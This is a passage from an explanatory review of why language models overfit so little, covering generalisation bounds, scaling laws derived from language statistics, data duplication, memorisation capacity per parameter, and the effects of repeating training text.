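Suppose a corpus consists of one long novel about a woman called Emma, and a model gives "Emma" a high probability wherever a name is due. The bound concerns how well the model predicts next tokens redrawn after the same passages, and "Emma" would still be a good guess there. The rule takes only a few bits to store, so the bound would be tight. But the model would do badly on any other novel. Having 100,000 tokens doesn't help, because they all come from one novel.

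Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge the limit but argue that the quantity still matters. Many different tokens could follow most contexts, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model cannot do well on fresh draws by repeating the corpus. They also estimated the quantity for four sizes of GPT-2, using LLaMA2-7B to draw the new tokens, and found correlations of 97.9% and 99.1% with the models' accuracy and perplexity on other datasets, which did contain new contexts. However, almost anything that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly over only four points.

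Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, do bound the loss on entirely new sequences. For N independent sequences of T tokens, their expected generalisation gap is at most

[2B(1 + 2c) + ln V] × √[ τ I / (2NT) ]

Here B is a limit on the size of the model's raw outputs, c is the context length, V is the vocabulary size and I is the amount of information the trained model contains about its training data. τ is a version of the mixing time, which measures how many tokens it takes for the text to become nearly independent of what came before. The effective sample size is therefore the number of tokens, NT, divided by τ.

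The bound multiplies the square root by a very large factor, about 40,000 with B = 10, a context of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257. Random guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats, so the square root would have to be below 0.0003 for the bound to be informative. Kavian and colleagues also prove a version without the context length in that factor, but it uses the mixing time of whole stretches of context, and that mixing time can be longer.

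In models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by AI, longer contexts lowered both training and test loss. Training loss usually fell more, so the gap between them widened. This is overfitting only in the weak sense, since models with longer contexts still predicted new stories better.

### A tighter bound that is still loose

Azuma's inequality allows for the possibility that the loss swings across its full range on every token. Finzi and colleagues replace it with an inequality that takes account of how much the losses really vary. Their bound still concerns new tokens after old contexts, but it has a better form. Its main term is proportional to C, the size of the compressed model in nats divided by the number of training tokens, where the older bound had √C. With N weights, D tokens and b bits per weight,

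C ≈ (N/D) × b × ln 2

For a typical model they assume 20 tokens per weight and 3 bits per weight, which makes C about 1/9. The bound on the gap is then the sum of four terms:

| Term | Where it comes from | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | Size of the model, times the loss from random guessing | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | Variation in the loss from token to token (Σ ≈ 0.1) | 0.03 |
| √(2C) | Capping the loss on very unlikely tokens | 0.47 |
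| Quantisation gap | Extra loss from rounding the weights | 0.10 |

The bound totals about 1.8 nats. Training loss is around 2 nats and random guessing gives about 11, so the bound rules out disastrous overfitting, but it would allow the held-out loss to be nearly twice the training loss. Finzi and colleagues describe the observed gap between the two losses as extremely small, at least when models make few passes over their data. The bound therefore doesn't explain most of why language models barely overfit.

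The bound also depends heavily on having plenty of text per weight. With GPT-3's ratio of text to weights and 3 bits per weight, C would be 1.2 and the first term alone would be 13 nats, worse than random guessing. The calculation therefore cannot cover GPT-3, the model that made the puzzle famous.

Finzi and colleagues argue that the true complexity of a large model might be far smaller than its weights suggest. Their argument involves sending someone the training corpus in compressed form. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first piece of text using the model's predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both train on it before moving on to the next piece. The total length of the message is the sum of the losses during training, and at the end the receiver has both the corpus and the trained model. If the receiver had already had the trained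 model, sending the corpus would have taken about as many bits as the trained model's total loss on the corpus. The difference between the two lengths estimates how much information the model contains.

The faster the loss flattens out, the less information the model has absorbed. For the Pythia models, the estimate of this information grew roughly as 600,000 × √N bits, where N is the number of weights. For a model with 1 billion weights, that is about 19 bits per weight, which isn't useful because rounding the weights already gets them down to 4 bits each. At 100 billion weights, it would be about 1.9 bits per weight. If the trend holds, the guarantee for the largest models should improve with size when data grows in step. But the largest Pythia model has 12 billion weights, which is below the point where the estimate becomes useful. As Finzi and colleagues say, the argument shows from the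 training curve that a model's complexity is low but doesn't explain why.

### What correlations teach

All these calculations treat the dependence between tokens as a disadvantage, but the model also learns from it. If the tokens in a text were independent, the best possible model would only need to know how common each one is.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses this to predict, in three steps, how quickly loss falls as a corpus grows.

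Tokens that are far apart are less strongly related. Cagnetta and colleagues measured how strongly the identity of one token depends on the identity of the token n places earlier, and found that this falls roughly as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about P^(−1/2). A real correlation is visible only if it is larger than that, which holds up to a distance of roughly

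n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

So the amount of training text limits how much earlier context a model can use effectively. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024) had made the same point using artificial languages, describing a finite training set as equivalent to a limited context window.

Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict, with diminishing returns. The remaining uncertainty falls towards its limit as n^(−γ). Putting n* in place of n gives the excess loss, the part that more data could remove:

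excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

These are the results for the two collections that Cagnetta and colleagues studied:

| Corpus | β | γ | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | Cut in excess loss from ten times the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 35% |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 28% |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models from scratch on different amounts of each corpus, and the measured losses fell at close to the predicted rates. The prediction partly depends on trained models, because counting cannot measure γ for long contexts, so they estimated it from the models' losses. Different model designs gave consistent values, though, which suggests that γ is a property of the text.

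The theory assumes that a model quickly learns to use every token within its reach, so the limit on reach determines the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for distances up to 12 tokens. Even with their largest training sets, the reach was only a few tens of tokens. They say it is still unknown whether the theory holds for corpora of trillions of tokens and contexts of more than 100,000 tokens.

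If it does, the excess loss depends only weakly on the exact number of independent examples. Suppose that dependence makes a corpus worth only a ninth of its tokens, as in the artificial data with ρ = 0.8. With an exponent of 0.185, the excess loss would be about 1.5 times as high as with independent tokens. The small exponent also means that adding text lowers the loss slowly. This theory describes how much a model can learn from its text and does not directly limit the generalisation gap.

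### Duplicated documents

So far, different documents have counted as independent, but web documents often are not, because sites copy news stories, licences, product descriptions and each other. Developers remove exact copies and near-copies, usually with hashing, which gives each document a short fingerprint so that a program can find matches quickly. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, note that even after aggressive deduplication, corpora contain near-copies, pages built from the same template and pages that say the same thing.

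To measure the damage from repeated text, researchers trained models with 34 to 344 million weights on a deduplicated collection of educational web pages. In each run, 90% of the training tokens came from documents that appeared once, and the other 10% came from a smaller pool of documents that each appeared R times. The total number of tokens stayed the same, so a higher R meant a smaller pool.

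The held-out loss was highest at an intermediate R. For the largest model, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated around 155 times. For the smallest, it was about 50,000 tokens repeated around 1,400 times. With few repeats, the pool is large and varied. With very many repeats, the pool is so small that the model can store it without giving up much else. In between, the model uses a lot of its capacity to store a pool that is still too small to be representative. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the same peak in a linear regression with too few features and some duplicated data points, so the effect isn't specific to language models.

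At its worst, repetition raised the loss by only 1% to 4.2%, depending on the model and the length of training. But loss falls so slowly with scale that making up the difference takes a lot of computing. For the model with 344 million weights, trained on 20 tokens per weight, the worst case gave the same loss as a run without repeats that used only 67% of the computing. In such a run, the model and the number of tokens would each be about 18% smaller. If duplicates were merely useless, replacing 10% of the tokens with them should raise the loss no more than training on 10% fewer tokens. The duplicates raised it by more than that, so counting unique tokens can overstate the value of a corpus.

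Chudnovsky and colleagues got the 33% figure by fitting a curve with three adjustable values to six runs, and they consider the hump the more reliable finding. Their models are also tiny by current standards, and a pool of exact copies is simpler than what deduplication leaves behind.

### Duplicates that only large models notice

Hashing cannot detect that a French page is a translation of an English one. For a small model, the two pages may be different examples, since one mostly teaches French spelling and the other English spelling. A larger model that has already learned both languages might learn nearly the same thing from each.

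In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a document and an altered copy of it would change a model's weights in similar directions. They altered 1,000 web documents by dropping words, swapping characters, changing the capitalisation or translating them into Chinese, French or German, then compared the gradients from the original and altered versions in models of different sizes. In weaker models, the gradients from an English page and its translation were often no more alike than those from two unrelated English pages. In more capable models, the gradients from the original and altered versions were consistently more alike than those from unrelated pages. The similarity also grew during training, and larger models reached a given level of similarity in fewer steps.

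Their formula for the effective number of documents is

n_eff = n / [1 + ρ(n − 1)/K]

where n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is now the share of the gradient's variation that depends on meaning and not on wording. This is essentially the design effect again, with the n/K documents that have the same meaning playing the part of the pupils in one class. Take a corpus of 1 billion documents with 100 million distinct meanings (invented numbers). If ρ is 0.1, the documents are worth 500 million independent ones. If ρ rises to 0.9 because the model has become better at seeing past the wording, they are worth 100 million. The corpus is the same, but it is effectively five times smaller for the better model.

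On the data view, training larger models on more text should protect them from overfitting, but these models may also get less from each additional document. A larger corpus adds to the problem because it contains more pages with the same meaning. Kazdan and colleagues used a separate model to represent the meaning of about 190 million documents as points in space, and measured the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour. As they added documents, the distances shrank at a steady rate up to about a million documents, and much faster beyond 10 million. For a collection of AI-written text, the change came at about a tenth of the size, so synthetic text may contain fewer independent examples than its token count suggests.

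They also trained models with 34 to 344 million weights on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. A limited pool barely affected the small models, but the harm to performance grew quickly with model size. A developer who tested only small models on such a corpus would therefore overestimate how well a large model would do.

Those training runs used exact copies, which Kazdan and colleagues call a pessimistic stand-in, because training models large enough to recognise duplicates by meaning was too expensive. The larger models also trained on more tokens and so saw each document in the pool more often, which partly built the result into the experiment. The evidence that a better model learns less from the same varied text is the similarity of gradients. But a translated page can still be useful if its gradient is similar to the original's, because both pages may contain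 something true that the model has not finished learning.

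## Do the parameters outnumber what the data can determine?

Much of the evidence for the learner view comes from over-parametrised networks, but most current large language models are not over-parametrised. They train on far more text than their weights could store. The largest models of 2020 to 2022 came close to being over-parametrised.

### Tokens per parameter

The simplest test is to divide the number of training tokens by the number of weights. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists both figures for the large models of that time, and *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives them for Llama 3 70B. The other rows use the developers' published numbers.

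| Model | Year | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
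| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 14.8 trillion | 22 (400 per active weight) |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion active) | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 (480 per active weight) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 7 billion | 5.93 trillion | 850 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 170 |

Soofi S, the German and English model of 2026, had more than 600 tokens per weight after the first phase of its training.

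DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them on each token. The number of active weights determines how much compute it takes to train on a token, but the total number matters more for overfitting, because every expert can store something. Counting all their weights, the two models had roughly as much training text per weight as Chinchilla.

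### Kaplan's rule for avoiding overfitting

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much text a model of a given size needs. They trained models on fractions of their corpus, with 10% dropout, and stopped each run once the held-out loss stopped falling. They then worked out the penalty for limited text, meaning the proportion by which the loss exceeded what the same model would reach with unlimited text. For N weights and D tokens, their fit was

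penalty = [1 + (N / 6.4×10¹³)^0.74 × (1.8×10¹³ / D)]^0.103 − 1

Runs that differed only in their random seed varied by about 0.02, so Kaplan and colleagues treated a penalty of that size as negligible. Solving for D gives roughly

D ≳ 5,000 × N^0.74

By this rule, a model with 1 billion weights needs about 23 billion tokens, the size of their whole corpus, and one with 175 billion weights needs about 1 trillion. Because the exponent is below 1, a model eight times as large needs only about five times as much text. The requirement falls from 23 tokens per weight at 1 billion weights to 6 at 175 billion.

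GPT-3 had less than a third of the trillion tokens, and the formula gives it a penalty of about 6%, yet Brown and colleagues saw hardly any overfitting. The two results are compatible because Kaplan and colleagues studied models trained repeatedly on the same text. Their standard run took 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens each, or 131 billion tokens, which is about six passes over the full corpus and many more over a fraction of it. The penalty therefore measures how much a limited corpus worsens the predictions of a model trained on it repeatedly. GPT-3's training was mostly a first pass, in which the size of the corpus makes no difference.

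The rule may also not hold for GPT-3 because Kaplan and colleagues derived it from models with at most 1.5 billion weights, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's number, and did not adjust the dropout rate to the size of the model or the corpus. A penalty is also not overfitting in the strong sense, where a larger model does worse than a smaller one on the same text. That never happens in their formula for the loss, because training stops in time.

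### What Chinchilla changed

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to spend a growing computing budget. With ten times as much computing, they suggested a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this advice with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion weights. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so at a fixed cost, doubling the weights means halving the tokens. They fitted the final loss with

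loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by training on too few tokens. The best division of compute between weights and tokens balances the last two terms. In the paper's results, weights and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per weight. By that ratio, GPT-3's training compute would have been best used on a model with about 51 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens.

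Hoffmann and colleagues tested the recommendation with Chinchilla, which took about as much computing to train as Gopher but had a quarter of the weights and more than four times the training tokens. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6% of the questions on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. They attribute part of their disagreement with the earlier advice to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule regardless of training length, which made training on less text look less effective than it could have been.

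These results don't involve overfitting. Every run covered less than one pass over the corpus, so Hoffmann and colleagues could estimate the held-out loss from the training loss, which was measured on text the model had not yet seen. No term in their formula for the loss increases with the number of weights. The ratio of 20 tokens per weight is a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text, so a model trained on 2 tokens per weight uses computation inefficiently but is not necessarily overfitted.

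*Cerebras-GPT* (2023) confirms on a different corpus that 20 training tokens per parameter is nearly optimal, and estimates that even large departures from this ratio raise the loss only a little. Developers now use far more than 20, and one advantage is that a smaller model is cheaper to run after training.

### How many bits a parameter can store

Tokens and weights are different kinds of things, so their ratio cannot show whether a model could store its training text. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a model over-parametrised if it has at least as many weights as separate skills to learn, but nobody can count the skills in a web crawl. Bits work better because they measure both how much information a text contains and how much a model can hold.

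Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much models can memorize by training them on random text. They drew each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a 64-token sequence carried 704. A model that assigns a sequence probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. If a trained model needs only 300 bits for a sequence, it must have stored the other 404 during training, because random text has no patterns to learn. The researchers added up these savings over the whole dataset and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped growing.

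The total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million weights stored 25.1 million bits, as much as 35,600 sequences contain. Doubling the size of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the space in a model's file is not used for this kind of storage.

With real text, a model can also save bits by learning English. Morris and colleagues therefore counted as memorisation only the bits a model saved beyond those saved by a reference model trained on much more data. They cut web text into pieces of 64 tokens, removed duplicates and ran the experiment on datasets of different sizes. The loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. This is double descent, as in the image networks, with the peak where the information in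 the data equals what the model can hold. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns.

The peak appeared after the training data had been repeated many times. At the standard setting of a million steps with 2,048 sequences each, a model would go through a set of 100,000 sequences about 20,000 times.

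### Comparing capacity with the corpus

To compare a model's capacity with its corpus, we need to know how many bits of information the text contains per token. A good model's loss is a reasonable measure because it includes only the information in each token that cannot be predicted from the preceding text. It therefore accounts for the dependence between neighbouring tokens, but not for pages that repeat each other.

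The calculation below takes the loss from another formula by Kaplan and colleagues, for models with unlimited text:

loss in nats = (8.8×10¹³ / N)^0.076

For 175 billion weights, the formula gives 1.60 nats, or 2.3 bits after dividing by ln 2. These results are rough because the formula comes from 2018 web text and much smaller models.

| Model | Tokens | Bits per token | Information in the text (trillion bits) | Capacity at 3.6 bits per weight (trillion bits) | Text ÷ capacity |
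|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, all training tokens | 300 billion | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3, repeated text counted once | 240 billion | 2.3 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.9 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 14 |
| Model with 8 billion weights | 15 trillion | 2.9 | 44 | 0.029 | 1,500 |

At 2.3 bits per token, a model can store its whole corpus if it has at most 1.6 training tokens per weight. GPT-3 was almost exactly at this threshold, with 1.7, while Gopher and MT-NLG, with 1.1 and 0.5, had more capacity than they needed. If capacity alone determined a model's position on the double descent curve, GPT-3 should have been near the peak and the other two beyond it. Yet Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, so being able to store its whole corpus clearly did not ruin its performance.

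Morris and colleagues use the model with 8 billion weights as an example. They estimate that its 15 trillion tokens take up about 7 terabytes, or 3.7 bits per token, which would raise the ratio from 1,500 to 1,900. At either ratio, the model could not store its corpus, so for models like this the learner view has to rely on preferences that act before the fit is exact.

Even so, the model could memorise a lot of text. At 2.9 bits per token, 29 billion bits would hold about 10 billion tokens, as much text as 100,000 novels. In practice the weights must also store grammar, facts and everything else the model has learned. A ratio of 1,500 rules out memorising most of the corpus, but not the small part that concerns supporters of the hidden-overfitting view.

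Morris and colleagues also used the ratio of capacity to data to predict how well loss-based membership inference would work. For a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on datasets of three sizes, the formula predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They measured 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. For models with 100 or more tokens per weight, the formula predicts 0.5 for the average text.

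### Later measurements of capacity

Other measurements range from about 0.8 to 4 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. This combines the figure from Morris and colleagues with an earlier estimate of 2 bits by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used invented biographies.

Part of the spread comes from the length of training. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained a small pretrained model with 2.2 million weights on random sequences. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They also tested LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays frozen, which stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Two adapters of almost the same size stored 2.03 and 3.06 bits, depending on which part of the network they modified, so capacity depends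 on more than the number of parameters.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, challenge the idea that capacity grows in proportion to size. They generated random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise them all. Lu and colleagues had estimated that storing all the facts in the database Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters. Basareh and colleagues think such estimates are too pessimistic because the models behind them were trained too briefly and with poorly tuned settings. When they allowed up to 40,000 training passes and tuned many settings at once, the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A network with 4,617 weights could memorise 49,920 facts, or about 11 facts per weight.

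However, that count leaves out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Every person, place or thing in these facts had its own token, so the table grew with the dataset and came to hold 99% of the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues included the table, they got 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, with signs of levelling off. Their result contradicts the proportional rule for one part of the network, but the total is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

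At any of these figures, the training text for the model with 8 billion weights held more than a thousand times what the model could store. The choice of figure matters for GPT-3, whose training text held twice what the model could store at 2 bits per parameter and about as much as it could store at 4 bits.

### Room to memorise and time to memorise

GPT-3 could perhaps have stored nearly all its training text, but it had very few chances to learn it. According to Basareh and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

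Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied the competition between memorising and learning a rule. They trained small transformers to do division on a clock face with p hours, where p is a prime number, using half of all possible questions for training and the other half for testing. With p = 113, the training set has 6,328 questions with 6.8 bits per answer, so memorising them all takes about 43,000 bits. Using random answers, Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter for these networks. At that capacity, a model needs about 55,000 parameters to memorise the training set.

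One might expect any model above that size to memorise first and generalise late, a pattern known as grokking. Song and Ye found instead that models with capacity well above the size of the dataset could still learn the rule at once. Delays appeared consistently only in larger models, roughly where memorising became faster than learning the rule. Memorising time depended on the share f of a model's capacity that the data would fill:

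passes needed ≈ 12 × e^(11f)

Models took about 3,100 passes to memorise data that would fill half their capacity, and about 37 to memorise data that would fill a tenth. Even the models with the most spare capacity needed around 15. Song and Ye fitted this curve to tiny networks on one kind of task and did not design it for web text. But if the pattern is even roughly similar for language models, a corpus that fills most of a model's capacity, as GPT-3's did, would take thousands of passes to memorise. GPT-3 made at most 3.4 passes over any source. Fresh data and limited training time therefore explain its small generalisation gap, even if it had enough capacity to overfit badly.

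These results also qualify the learner view. The models found the rule without memorising first because, at that size, learning the rule was quicker than memorising the data. In larger networks, memorising was quicker, so extra size can favour memorisation when a model goes through the same data many times.

### Matching whole probability distributions

A much stricter count comes from the whole probability distributions that a model has to produce. If the vocabulary has V tokens, a distribution over them has V − 1 free numbers, since the probabilities must add up to 1. Matching n unrelated distributions after n different contexts means hitting n(V − 1) targets. A model with k parameters has only k numbers to adjust, so it can do this in general for at most

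n ≤ k / (V − 1)

contexts. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, prove this limit for models whose output changes smoothly with their weights, and they show that even a transformer with one layer can reach it up to a constant factor. If the distributions come from counting what follows each context in a finite corpus, their limit is about twice as high.

With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are enough to set arbitrary next-token distributions for about 3.5 million contexts. Its training text contained about 240 billion positions, nearly 70,000 times as many. Even GPT-3 therefore had far too few parameters to set the distribution at each position independently, although, measured in bits, they could almost store the corpus.

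The counts differ because real training requires much less than fitting arbitrary distributions. Long contexts almost never recur, so the corpus supplies only one next token for each, and fitting it means making that token the most probable one. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that about √N parameters are enough to memorise one label for each of N contexts. For 240 billion contexts, that would be only about 490,000 parameters. But the proof relies on extremely precise weights. Storing the 0.55 trillion bits in GPT-3's text in 490,000 weights would take more than a million bits per weight, and real weights have 16 or 32. In practice, the number of bits in the weights limits memorisation long before the theoretical limit on labels is reached.

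Real contexts also have related continuations, so one adjustment to the weights can improve many predictions. Pretraining is also not meant to fit every token exactly. At the estimated loss of 1.6 nats, GPT-3 gave the actual next token a probability of about 0.2 on average (geometric mean), whereas a model that fitted every token exactly would give it a probability of 1.

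## What happens when the same text is used more than once?

Repeating the training text is the best test of the three views because it removes the fresh data while keeping the model and the task the same. GPT-3 combined a very large network with mostly fresh text, so its success could be due to either. When a large network is trained on a small corpus fifty times, only its size can protect it from overfitting.

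If the data view is right, held-out loss should fall more slowly with each pass over the same text and eventually rise, because training steps are only sure to lower it on average when the text is new. The rise should come sooner in models with more weights per unique token. If the learner view is right, large networks should still generalize well, as image networks do when they train on the same photographs for many passes. Held-out loss should level off, or rise and then fall again as in double descent, and larger models should do at least as well as smaller ones. If the hidden-overfitting view is right, the damage should appear first in places where the average loss doesn't reveal it.

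### Early results

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained models of different sizes for 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens came from text that the model saw once, and 10% came from a small subset that it saw many times. When the subset was 0.1% of the tokens and was repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text about as well as a normal model half its size or smaller.

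Repetition did the most harm at about the point where the model had memorised the subset, and both fewer and more repeats did less. Chudnovsky and colleagues later found the same pattern. With 90% of the tokens repeated, held-out loss fell, rose and fell again within a single run. Repetition therefore did harm, as expected on the data view, but double descent also appeared, as expected on the learner view.

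Repeated training text can harm a model more than its average loss shows. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by measuring how well models predicted the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book repeated eleven times. When 3% of the training tokens were repeats, and the text was repeated the most harmful number of times, models copied as badly as normal models a third of their size, but their overall held-out loss matched that of models at most 15% smaller. Repetition also did more damage than the overall loss suggested to the parts of the network that continue a pattern by looking up what followed it earlier.

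Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, got more encouraging results by repeating the whole corpus. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens.

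They summarised their results by converting repeated tokens into an equivalent number of fresh ones. For U unique tokens and R passes,

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/15))]

By this formula, four passes over a text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, 16 passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much. The formula therefore implies that further repetition can become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this was wrong in extreme cases. In some of their runs, such as those with 44 passes, held-out loss rose partway through training, and the formula badly underestimated the final loss.

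Still, a model learns much less from a small corpus in one pass than it could. Under the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, a corpus of 100 million tokens would be used once, to train a model with about 7 million parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues cut the loss by more than half by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and passes.

### Larger models and a fixed corpus

The experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* used a fixed corpus of 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 2,000 novels, and put no limit on computing. A model with 300 million parameters improved for a while and then got worse with further passes through the corpus. The researchers then tried several model sizes, tuning the number of passes and the learning rate for each. The model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss on held-out text than the one with 600 million.

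This is overfitting in the strong sense, both with more training and with a larger model. The larger model had seven weights for every unique token, so at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could have stored the whole corpus several times over.

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw the same trend in ordinary next-token models trained for 96 passes over a billion tokens. Increasing model size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters worsened both held-out loss and benchmark scores.

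Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, built the harm into a formula. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 passes. They started from the Chinchilla formula for the loss and added one term:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(RU)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

N is the number of weights and P is a constant fitted to the runs. A repeated token lowers the third term, just as a fresh token would, but it now also raises the last term, the overfitting penalty. Doubling the model's size doubles the penalty, and doubling the corpus halves it. In a longer version of the formula, which fits better, each extra pass does more harm than the one before.

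To test the formula, they fixed the corpus at 500 million tokens and the computing budget at 2×10¹⁹ operations. They then trained the model that each of three formulas predicted would be best:

| Formula | Weights | Passes | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (treats repeats as fresh text) | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
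| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The largest model performed best, although it had more than four weights per unique token. It also outperformed a model with 700 million weights that stopped after five passes and had a perplexity of 18.48. This somewhat supports the learner view, since extra size helped as long as the model made few passes over the text.

Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to constants that the earlier study had taken from the Chinchilla paper. These constants fit the earlier study's own single-pass runs poorly, and when Lovelace and colleagues refitted them to those runs, the two analyses agreed.

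### What a repeated token is worth

Four passes over the same text did almost no harm in one study, while a hundred repeats of a tiny subset did a lot of harm in another. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, explain much of this conflict by separating two comparisons. Comparing R passes over U tokens with a single pass over the same U tokens shows whether the extra passes were worthwhile. Comparing them with a single pass over RU fresh tokens shows how much the model lost from the shortage of fresh text.

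The first comparison gives the value of a repeated token. Suppose two passes over 100 million tokens give the same held-out loss as one pass over 190 million fresh tokens. The 100 million repeated tokens lowered the loss as much as 90 million fresh ones would have, so each was worth 0.9 of a fresh token.

Chai and Xiong measured this for models with 23 million to 361 million weights, not counting the embedding table. They trained the models on web text for 1 to 16 passes, with 5 to 300 training tokens per weight. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one at every budget. With eight passes, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 of a fresh one at 300 training tokens per weight, and nothing or less at 5. They also estimated the number of passes at which the average repeated token falls to half the value of a fresh one:

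passes ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens per weight)^0.24

That is about five passes at 20 tokens per weight and about ten at 300, and it hardly depends on the model's size.

These results show that fresh text has less of an advantage over text used a second time than a strict reading of the data view suggests. This is probably because one pass leaves little trace of the text in the weights, as the membership inference tests found. The weights are then still almost independent of the text at the second pass, so that pass works nearly as well as the first.

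For the second comparison, Chai and Xiong found that the cost of repetition follows a single quantity:

excess loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

N counts all the weights, including the embedding table. Because the exponent is close to 1, the penalty for repeating text is nearly proportional to the number of extra passes and to the number of weights per unique token. The formula accounted for 96% of the variation among the runs where the penalty was large enough to measure.

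The table applies it to a model with plenty of text and to one with very little:

| Case | Weights | Unique tokens | Passes | z | Excess loss (bits per byte) | Within the range of the experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus-rich | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.000006 | No, extrapolated |
| Corpus-rich | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 4 | 0.0016 | 0.00002 | No, extrapolated |
| Corpus-poor | 100 million | 100 million | 4 | 3 | 0.07 | Yes |
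| Corpus-poor | 100 million | 100 million | 10 | 9 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Corpus-poor, larger model | 1 billion | 100 million | 4 | 30 | 0.77 | No, extrapolated |

When text is plentiful, repeating it raises the loss by far less than the 0.002 bits per byte that Chai and Xiong could detect. A developer with 15 trillion good tokens could train on them four times and do almost as well as with 60 trillion different tokens.

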